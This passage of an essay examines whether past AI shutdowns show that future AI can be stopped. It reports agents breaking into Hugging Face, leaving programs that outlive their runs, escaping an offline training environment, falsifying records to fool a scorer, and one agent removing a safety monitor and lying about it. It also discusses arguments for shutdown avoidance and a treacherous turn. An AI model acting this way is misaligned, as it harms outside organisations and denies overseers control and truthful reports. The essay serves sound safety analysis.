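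OpenAI also had to clean its own systems. In the early hours of 20 July, its staff ended six programs that agents had started, deleted 22 administrator accounts and disabled 311 storage areas used for messages. It then began rebuilding the whole affected group of computers, which is slower than removing known changes one by one but also removes changes nobody has found.

In the break-in of 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found keys and code left over from the earlier activity and used them to regain administrator access. Turning off the model behind the earlier activity would not have prevented this, because the later agents needed only the files.

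Wijk and colleagues describe agents that prepared for the end of their runs in similar ways. The agent that started the main message board passed its notes to a newer agent with more time left. Others set up small programs to send information back to the group after their own runs had finished, and at least one of these programs worked. Ending such a run may not stop everything it started, so the operator has to check for anything still running.

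### The pauses at OpenAI

OpenAI also stopped work that had played no part in the attack. It wrote in August that it had immediately paused any work in its research clusters that let one of its most capable models run code or use tools that reached the internet. It soon restored a restricted way to run code, then reviewed the rest case by case.

On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reported that some smaller training runs had resumed by then, but the largest remained on hold. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

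| What OpenAI stopped | When it stopped | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitGym tests | 19–20 July | Still disabled when OpenAI published its report on 26 August |
| The internal research model | 23–29 July | Encrypted and stored |
| Frontier models using code or internet tools in research | After the July incident | Returned case by case |
| Reinforcement learning on models intended for release | Two weeks, announced 18 August | Smaller runs resumed first |
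| Largest planned training run | On hold by 18 August | Restarted 28 August |
| Frontier training | After 20 September | Resumed 1 October, without the live internet |

Stopping an unreleased model is cheaper than withdrawing a popular product, but it still costs money. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing for OpenAI's investigation alone probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. The company expected its new monitoring to increase the computing needed for parts of its training by an average of 20%. It also complained of research delays, which matter a great deal to a company racing its competitors.

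OpenAI now sends its most serious alerts to staff at any hour and expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. This reverses the burden of proof. On 27 June, the test continued because nobody was convinced that it had to stop. O'Brien and colleagues had recommended settling such decisions in advance.

According to its report, OpenAI is also building software that can stop every test of a given kind at once, and a system that ends a test if nobody answers the alert. This suggests that in July staff had no single, reliable way to stop all the tests.

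The company says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That may be true, but the alert of 27 June came two weeks before the break-in. So the 30-minute rule is probably the more important change, if staff follow it even when a pause would delay an important model.

### The September pause and training without the internet

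The new controls failed to contain another agent in September. It was training in an environment meant to have no internet access, but it got out and reached another company's chatbot, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI paused its frontier training in response. IANS's *Rogue AI threat* dates the incident to 2 September, but OpenAI's statement, quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), gives 20 September.

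The pause ended on 1 October, when OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models. Before that, it had teams of its own agents look for ways out of the training environment. They found previously unknown software flaws and weaknesses in almost every service that still had an outside connection, including those for logging and checking identities. OpenAI says it fixed the problems. It will now use such tests when deciding whether training and evaluation can safely go ahead.

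On 23 October, OpenAI announced that it would train its most capable models without access to the live internet. The models use saved web pages and simulated sites instead. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that the rule will last until better safeguards justify wider access, and that the company did not say what those safeguards would be. OpenAI set the conditions for ending the pause and decided itself that it had met them, and it will do the same with the offline rule.

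The rule is still a sensible response to what went wrong in July, because a developer's slow reaction does much less harm if its agent can't reach other companies' computers. But OpenAI's test agents kept finding gaps in the barrier, and the company claims only that they found no route to the internet that they could easily use while hiding from its monitors. The rule also covers only training and most testing. Models trained offline will still go online once they become products, because customers buy agents to browse real websites and use real applications.

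Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests. The company had never deployed the model, so it did not withdraw a system from use.

### Incidents at Anthropic and in outside tests

Anthropic had similar problems. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The disclosure came at least three months after the earliest tests, though its date doesn't show when Anthropic first knew. IANS later reported that Claude had also taken unintended actions on outside websites, including some US government sites, and that the White House had directed AI companies to secure their systems.

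In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, Anthropic said it had halted external hacking tests and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. By October it was also restricting internet access for its newest models, according to The New Indian Express' *OpenAI to train AI models without internet access*.

Outside organizations sometimes run the tests. OpenAI described separate incidents involving its models in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, and by Irregular, a security company. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access to make its test realistic, whereas Irregular had done so by mistake. The outside tester is often in the best position to notice a problem and end the run, so the developer's own alarms and 30-minute rule may not help.

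### Whether any agent tried to avoid being stopped

Neither OpenAI's technical report nor the main findings of Wijk and colleagues include a case of an agent acting to prevent people from stopping it. The agents did try to hide their cheating. Wijk and colleagues found signs that at least 20% of the agents they studied were interested in altering their own records, and about 7% had falsified parts of those records, apparently as small experiments. Whenever the agents gave a motive in their reasoning, it was to deceive the automated scorer. OpenAI likewise found little evidence that agents tried to mislead human reviewers.

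An agent's motive for falsifying a record makes little difference to an investigator. An agent that hides its actions from a scorer can also unintentionally hide them from the people who might have stopped it, so detection takes longer.

When Hugging Face locked the agents out, some mistook the loss of access for a technical fault. One wrote that the service was probably overloaded and that it would wait. Another told the group that a password no longer worked. Agents also saved notes on the message board in case their computers restarted. The notes mainly let them carry on with their tasks, though saving them could look like self-preservation.

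If these agents were protecting anything, it was usually the group's project, and some gave up their own runs for it. Agents asked others in the group to try experiments that would probably make them fail their tasks, and several agreed because the results might help the rest. One tried to delay its experiment by two hours, writing that its "gut" was against throwing away the time it had left, but then decided to keep its promise.

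This evidence has two important weaknesses. OpenAI limited the outside investigation to events up to 13 July, so it did not cover how agents behaved on 19 July, when OpenAI began stopping them. Fortune (2026) gives the starting date as 7 July, while Wijk and colleagues give 26 June. The investigators also had too much material to read themselves, so they left much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They saw no sign that it had lied to them but could not rule it out.

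A later incident came closer to interfering with human control. In October, a GPT-6 Astra agent doing coding work inside OpenAI removed a safety monitor and then lied about it, according to a second-hand account in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI goes offline; agents still talk via CPU cache*. The account doesn't explain why, so it doesn't show that the agent was trying to stay in operation.

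## What past withdrawals can show about AI that resists being switched off

Nobody has shown that any of the withdrawn systems tried to resist. Supporters of the switch-off objection can take comfort from that, and argue as follows:

1. When people noticed that an AI system was doing harm, they stopped it.
2. Future AI systems will resemble these systems in the ways that made stopping them possible.
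3. People will therefore be able to stop harmful AI systems in future.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. But the premise about the past is based only on known cases, and the premise about the future rests on the assumption that more capable systems won't plan to avoid being stopped, which is what people worry they might do.

### Harm that nobody recorded

A collection of past withdrawals includes only the systems that people succeeded in withdrawing, so it can't show how often people fail to stop harmful AI. To measure how reliably people stop it, a researcher would have to divide the number of harmful systems that people withdrew by the total number of harmful systems, including those whose harm nobody noticed.

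The two best-known public collections can't supply that total. The AI Incident Database catalogues events in which AI harmed people or society, relying mainly on news reports that people submit. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) reports that it held more than 750 incidents. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), which used the database to study how people respond to AI failures, warns that the database is neither complete nor representative. Only a very small fraction of the incidents covered in the media reach it, almost all of them from reports in English.

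The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has a more automated monitor. It uses a news service that processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. The monitor covers hazards as well as actual harm. It doesn't rely on volunteers, but it still misses harm that never makes the news.

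*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes six filters that an incident must pass to enter an AI incident database. Someone must detect the harm, recognise it as an AI failure, keep a record, and pass that record to a person who reports it. The report must then be picked up by the database and judged relevant. If each filter let through half of the incidents that reached it, fewer than 2% would enter the database. The real rates are unknown and vary from case to case. Dramatic, novel harm to outspoken English-speaking consumers is the most likely to get through, and the Tay and Bing Chat incidents fit that description fairly well.

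Developers know far more about their own systems than outsiders do. According to an Axios report cited in Homeland Security News Wire's *The ‘War Games’ Problem* (2026), AI companies are investigating tens of thousands of incidents involving their agents. By comparison, *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of what listed companies tell investors about AI risks, drew on 1,901 public incidents. Many of the companies' incidents may be trivial, and the companies may define an incident differently from the public databases, but outsiders cannot check.

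Missing cases could make the true withdrawal rate higher or lower than the recorded one. Suppose a database holds 100 incidents, 60 of which ended in a withdrawal, and misses another 900. The recorded rate is 60%, but the true rate would be 87% if companies quietly withdrew the system in 810 of the missing incidents, and 15% if they did so in only 90.

The direction of the error is clearer for detection times, where recent failures seem to be found faster than they really are because the ones that take longest to find are still undetected. The Dutch student grant score ran for about 11 years before journalists exposed it. A similar fault that began in 2024 and took as long to find would not appear in any collection until about 2035.

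Noticing the harm was also not always enough to stop it. Australian officials had strong evidence against Robodebt before it began, and Grok still made many of the images that had caused the outrage after xAI restricted it. The cases support a narrower claim, that when one organisation ran every copy of a system and decided to stop it, the system stopped. The switch itself therefore usually works, provided that the organisation decides to use it and the system does not interfere.

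### Why a chess robot might protect its plug

The argument that a capable AI would avoid being switched off predates Stuart Russell's version. In a March 2008 talk, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) asks the audience to imagine a chess-playing robot that chooses whatever actions are most likely to win games. It can't win any more games once someone turns it off, so it gives a very low score to any action that lets this happen and will try to stop people from unplugging it.

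In an invented example, a game-playing robot can expect to win 1,000 more games if left on, but there is a 10% chance that its owner will unplug it tomorrow. If it does nothing, it can expect 900 wins. If it blocks access to the plug, which takes as long as winning five games, it can expect 995, so it blocks access simply to win more games.

The result assumes that the robot cares about more than the current game, since otherwise it would lose little if someone unplugged it tomorrow. It also assumes that the robot knows about the plug and can block access to it without too much difficulty. Omohundro expects resistance unless engineers design the robot very carefully, so even on his account it is a default that good design might prevent. He doubts that simple barriers would work, however, because an intelligent system would treat them as further problems to solve.

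The withdrawn chatbots mostly don't meet these conditions. Tay had no apparent ability to plan, and Bing Chat could do no more than write hostile messages. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 come closer, because they pursued a goal over several days and worked around barriers. That fits Omohundro's prediction about barriers but doesn't confirm his prediction about self-protection, since, as far as anyone has found, the agents didn't try to stop OpenAI from ending their runs. In recent laboratory experiments, some models have interfered with attempts to shut them down, but in artificial situations that researchers designed to test for this.

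Some critics think it is a mistake to talk about AI motives at all. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018), a blog post from Utrecht University, calls Omohundro's drives fantasies. *The ‘War Games’ Problem*, an article by a law scholar, says that only humans go rogue, and that headlines about rogue agents wrongly suggest AI companies could have done little about them. The complaint about headlines is fair, but the same article warns that software with a fixed objective and no stated limits will pursue every option for achieving it. Omohundro's robot does this, so denying that machines have human motives does not refute his argument.

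A better objection is that nobody has yet built the kind of system he describes, which pursues a stable goal for years. Today's models learn to imitate text and then to produce answers that score well, and it is uncertain what goals, if any, this gives them. The withdrawn chatbots fit the sceptics' view, but they can't show what a system trained to work alone for months would do.

### The treacherous turn

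Even a long run of good behaviour might not be reassuring. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from the philosopher's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, describes a hypothetical future in which driverless trucks sometimes crash and military drones sometimes fire at innocent people. Accidents decline as engineers make the systems smarter, so people conclude that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then build a far more capable system, which behaves perfectly in a closed test environment but turns on them after they release it.

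A weak AI system with bad goals does best by cooperating, because people could stop it if it misbehaved. Once it is strong enough that they can't, it no longer has that reason to cooperate. Bostrom calls this change the treacherous turn. *Treacherous Turn*, a page on the AI Alignment Forum, says that an agent may want to appear friendly until it can resist being shut down. If that is right, shutdowns will be easy up to that point whether or not later systems are dangerous.

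A system might even accept being switched off. Bostrom suggests that an AI might not care about its own survival if it expected its makers to replace it with another that has similar goals. It could then deliberately fail in a way that gives engineers false confidence in the next design. This is much more speculative. In July, some of OpenAI's agents did give up their own runs to help the group, but there is no sign that they meant to mislead anyone about future systems.

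People should be suspicious of an argument that can explain away any amount of good behaviour. Bostrom makes such an argument when he denies that people can infer that an AI is safe from the fact that it seems safe. Danaher's *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (2015) compares this to a defence of belief in God. Some believers say that apparently pointless suffering is no evidence against God, because humans can't know what greater good it might serve.

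Danaher sees two ways to take this idea. If it means that people in 2015 should have suspected IBM's quiz-playing computer Watson of hiding its intelligence, it looks absurd. It resembles David Hume's argument that past sunrises can't prove the sun will rise tomorrow, which people sensibly ignore in daily life. But if Bostrom is right about what a superintelligence could do, people should be even more worried than he is, and should perhaps stop all AI research immediately. Danaher doesn't choose between the two, and asks the field to reconsider how seriously it should take scenarios that are merely possible.

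A reasonable position between these two is to doubt some past tests but not all of them. Engineers had good reason to think that Watson and Tay couldn't carry out a long deception. The doubt becomes serious when a system can tell that someone is testing it and has something to gain by cheating. In July 2026, some of OpenAI's agents falsified small parts of their records to fool an imagined scorer. That makes concealment harder to dismiss as hypothetical than it was in 2015, though it is much less than behaving well for years while waiting for an opportunity.

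### The case for gradual deployment

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the best version of the optimistic view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, written before the incidents of 2026. They expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did, because organisations take time to change and are careful with dangerous tasks. A system would have to prove reliable in minor jobs long before anyone trusted it with major ones. In their example, someone tells a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible, and it breaks traffic laws or steals the paperclips. This would lead to "immediate shutdown and redesign", so a robot like that would never control anything important.

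They regard deception as an engineering problem, since developers can examine the inside of a model and better AI helps them catch deceptive AI. They don't want to depend on the model behaving well or on one company's off switch, so they favour resilience, a society's ability to absorb a shock and keep functioning. This includes giving software only the access it needs, adding circuit breakers that stop a process when it crosses a limit, and securing the computers that a rogue system or a criminal might attack.

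The cases strongly support this last part. In July 2026, Hugging Face's own defences helped to end the attack, while OpenAI's off switch did nothing. Companies also shut down products that embarrass them, as the two essayists would expect.

Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that AI systems will have to prove reliable before organisations depend on them fits the cases less well. Human Services in Australia adopted income averaging for Robodebt even though its own test had gone badly, and Michigan let software accuse people of fraud without any human check. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that poorly controlled AI will make too many errors to be good business, but Robodebt's errors looked like savings, and users rated GPT-4o's flattering answers highly. An organisation can easily give a harmful system a larger role if the harm improves its figures.

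Gradual deployment also offers little protection from a system that does damage during testing. Narayanan and Kapoor address this problem in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* (AI as Normal Technology, September 2026). They argue that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, but that controlling more capable agents remains unsolved and will require research, usable tools and changes in how AI companies work. They are cautiously optimistic that control can keep up. Their position is much more careful than the switch-off objection, because it makes safety depend on work that people have yet to do.

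80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* is more pessimistic about the same incidents. The group, which advises people on careers that address major global problems, points out that a similar swarm could have attacked a hospital or a bank, and that companies have already trained more capable systems. It thinks losing control of powerful AI could cause a global catastrophe within one to ten years. The incidents show that agents can escape and that their developer may be slow to notice, but they are weaker evidence for the timetable, which also depends on how quickly agents gain abilities nobody has yet seen them use.

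### How far an easy shutdown should change anyone's mind

Bayes' rule shows how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. What matters is how much more likely the evidence would be if the belief were true than if it were false. The rule is:

new belief = (prior × chance if true) / (prior × chance if true + (1 − prior) × chance if false)

Take someone who is 50% confident that people will be able to control future AI, and who then learns that companies have shut down chatbots easily. These easy shutdowns were very likely if future AI will be controllable, say 99%. But they were also very likely if it won't be, say 95%, because a chatbot that can't plan is easy to turn off whatever its successors turn out to be like. All three numbers are invented for illustration. They give:

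(0.5 × 0.99) / (0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 0.495 / 0.97 ≈ 0.51

The person should now be about 51% confident. Easy shutdowns are good news, but they barely help distinguish a safe future from a dangerous one.

After the first few chatbot shutdowns, further cases add little evidence because the chatbots were easy to turn off for the same reason. Ten shutdowns with these same odds would raise confidence to about 60% if they were independent, but they are not. A shutdown of a system that understood the switch, could disable it and had something to gain by doing so would be much more informative.

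By the same reasoning, pessimists can't treat weak evidence against an uncontrollable future as a sign that it is likely. The 50% starting point in the example was only an assumption. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that there is no useful set of similar past events for calculating the odds of an AI catastrophe. If they are right, there is also no such set for showing that the odds are negligible, and a list of withdrawn chatbots can't serve as one.

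### Why slow detection may be better evidence

The delays are more informative than the shutdowns because people caused most of the delays. Officials disbelieved the victims, a complaint about Sydney apparently never reached the right team, and OpenAI's staff saw a warning and let the test continue. When AI is more capable, organisations will still have busy employees, unclear alarms and reasons to avoid bad news, but the AI may not be as passive as the early chatbots were.

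The faults in these systems were also easy to notice. None of the chatbots or government scores concealed them, and Robodebt's errors appeared in letters to the people it harmed. Noticing such visible faults quickly would be only weak evidence that people can notice harder ones, but being slow to notice them is a bad sign. Suppose someone is 50% confident that people will notice a dangerous AI in time. If past delays like these had a 40% chance of occurring when that belief is true and an 80% chance when it is false, confidence should fall to 33%. These numbers are invented too, but a large gap between them is easier to defend than a large gap between the chances of an easy chatbot shutdown.

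An AI system can keep running without resisting shutdown if nobody has identified it. In Harvard Magazine's *Treat AI Like a New Species, Harvard Scientist Says*, Joshua Joseph, an AI scientist at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, lists three requirements for stopping a rogue agent. People have to trace the harm to the agent, locate the hardware it runs on and whoever is responsible for it, and have some way to force that hardware off. The attack on Hugging Face was hard to trace, but the agents were running on computers OpenAI controlled, so the company could stop them once it understood what was happening. An agent running in a country that refused to help, or spread across many owners' machines, would be harder to stop even after someone had found it.

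Slow detection in past cases is limited evidence. The longest delays involved scattered victims whom officials suspected of cheating, and a catastrophe might be far more obvious than a false debt. Organisations can also learn, as OpenAI did when it tightened its rules for responding to alerts. But harm may become obvious only when it is too late to prevent, and alarms would be less useful against a system that hid its actions.

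Drills would provide better evidence than past withdrawals of chatbots or benefit systems. A company could secretly give one of its agents a harmless task that looks like an attack, then time how long its staff take to notice, agree to stop it and find every copy. It could make later drills harder by instructing the agent to hide. The results would show whether people could catch an AI that was trying to avoid detection, but not what an AI with goals of its own would do.
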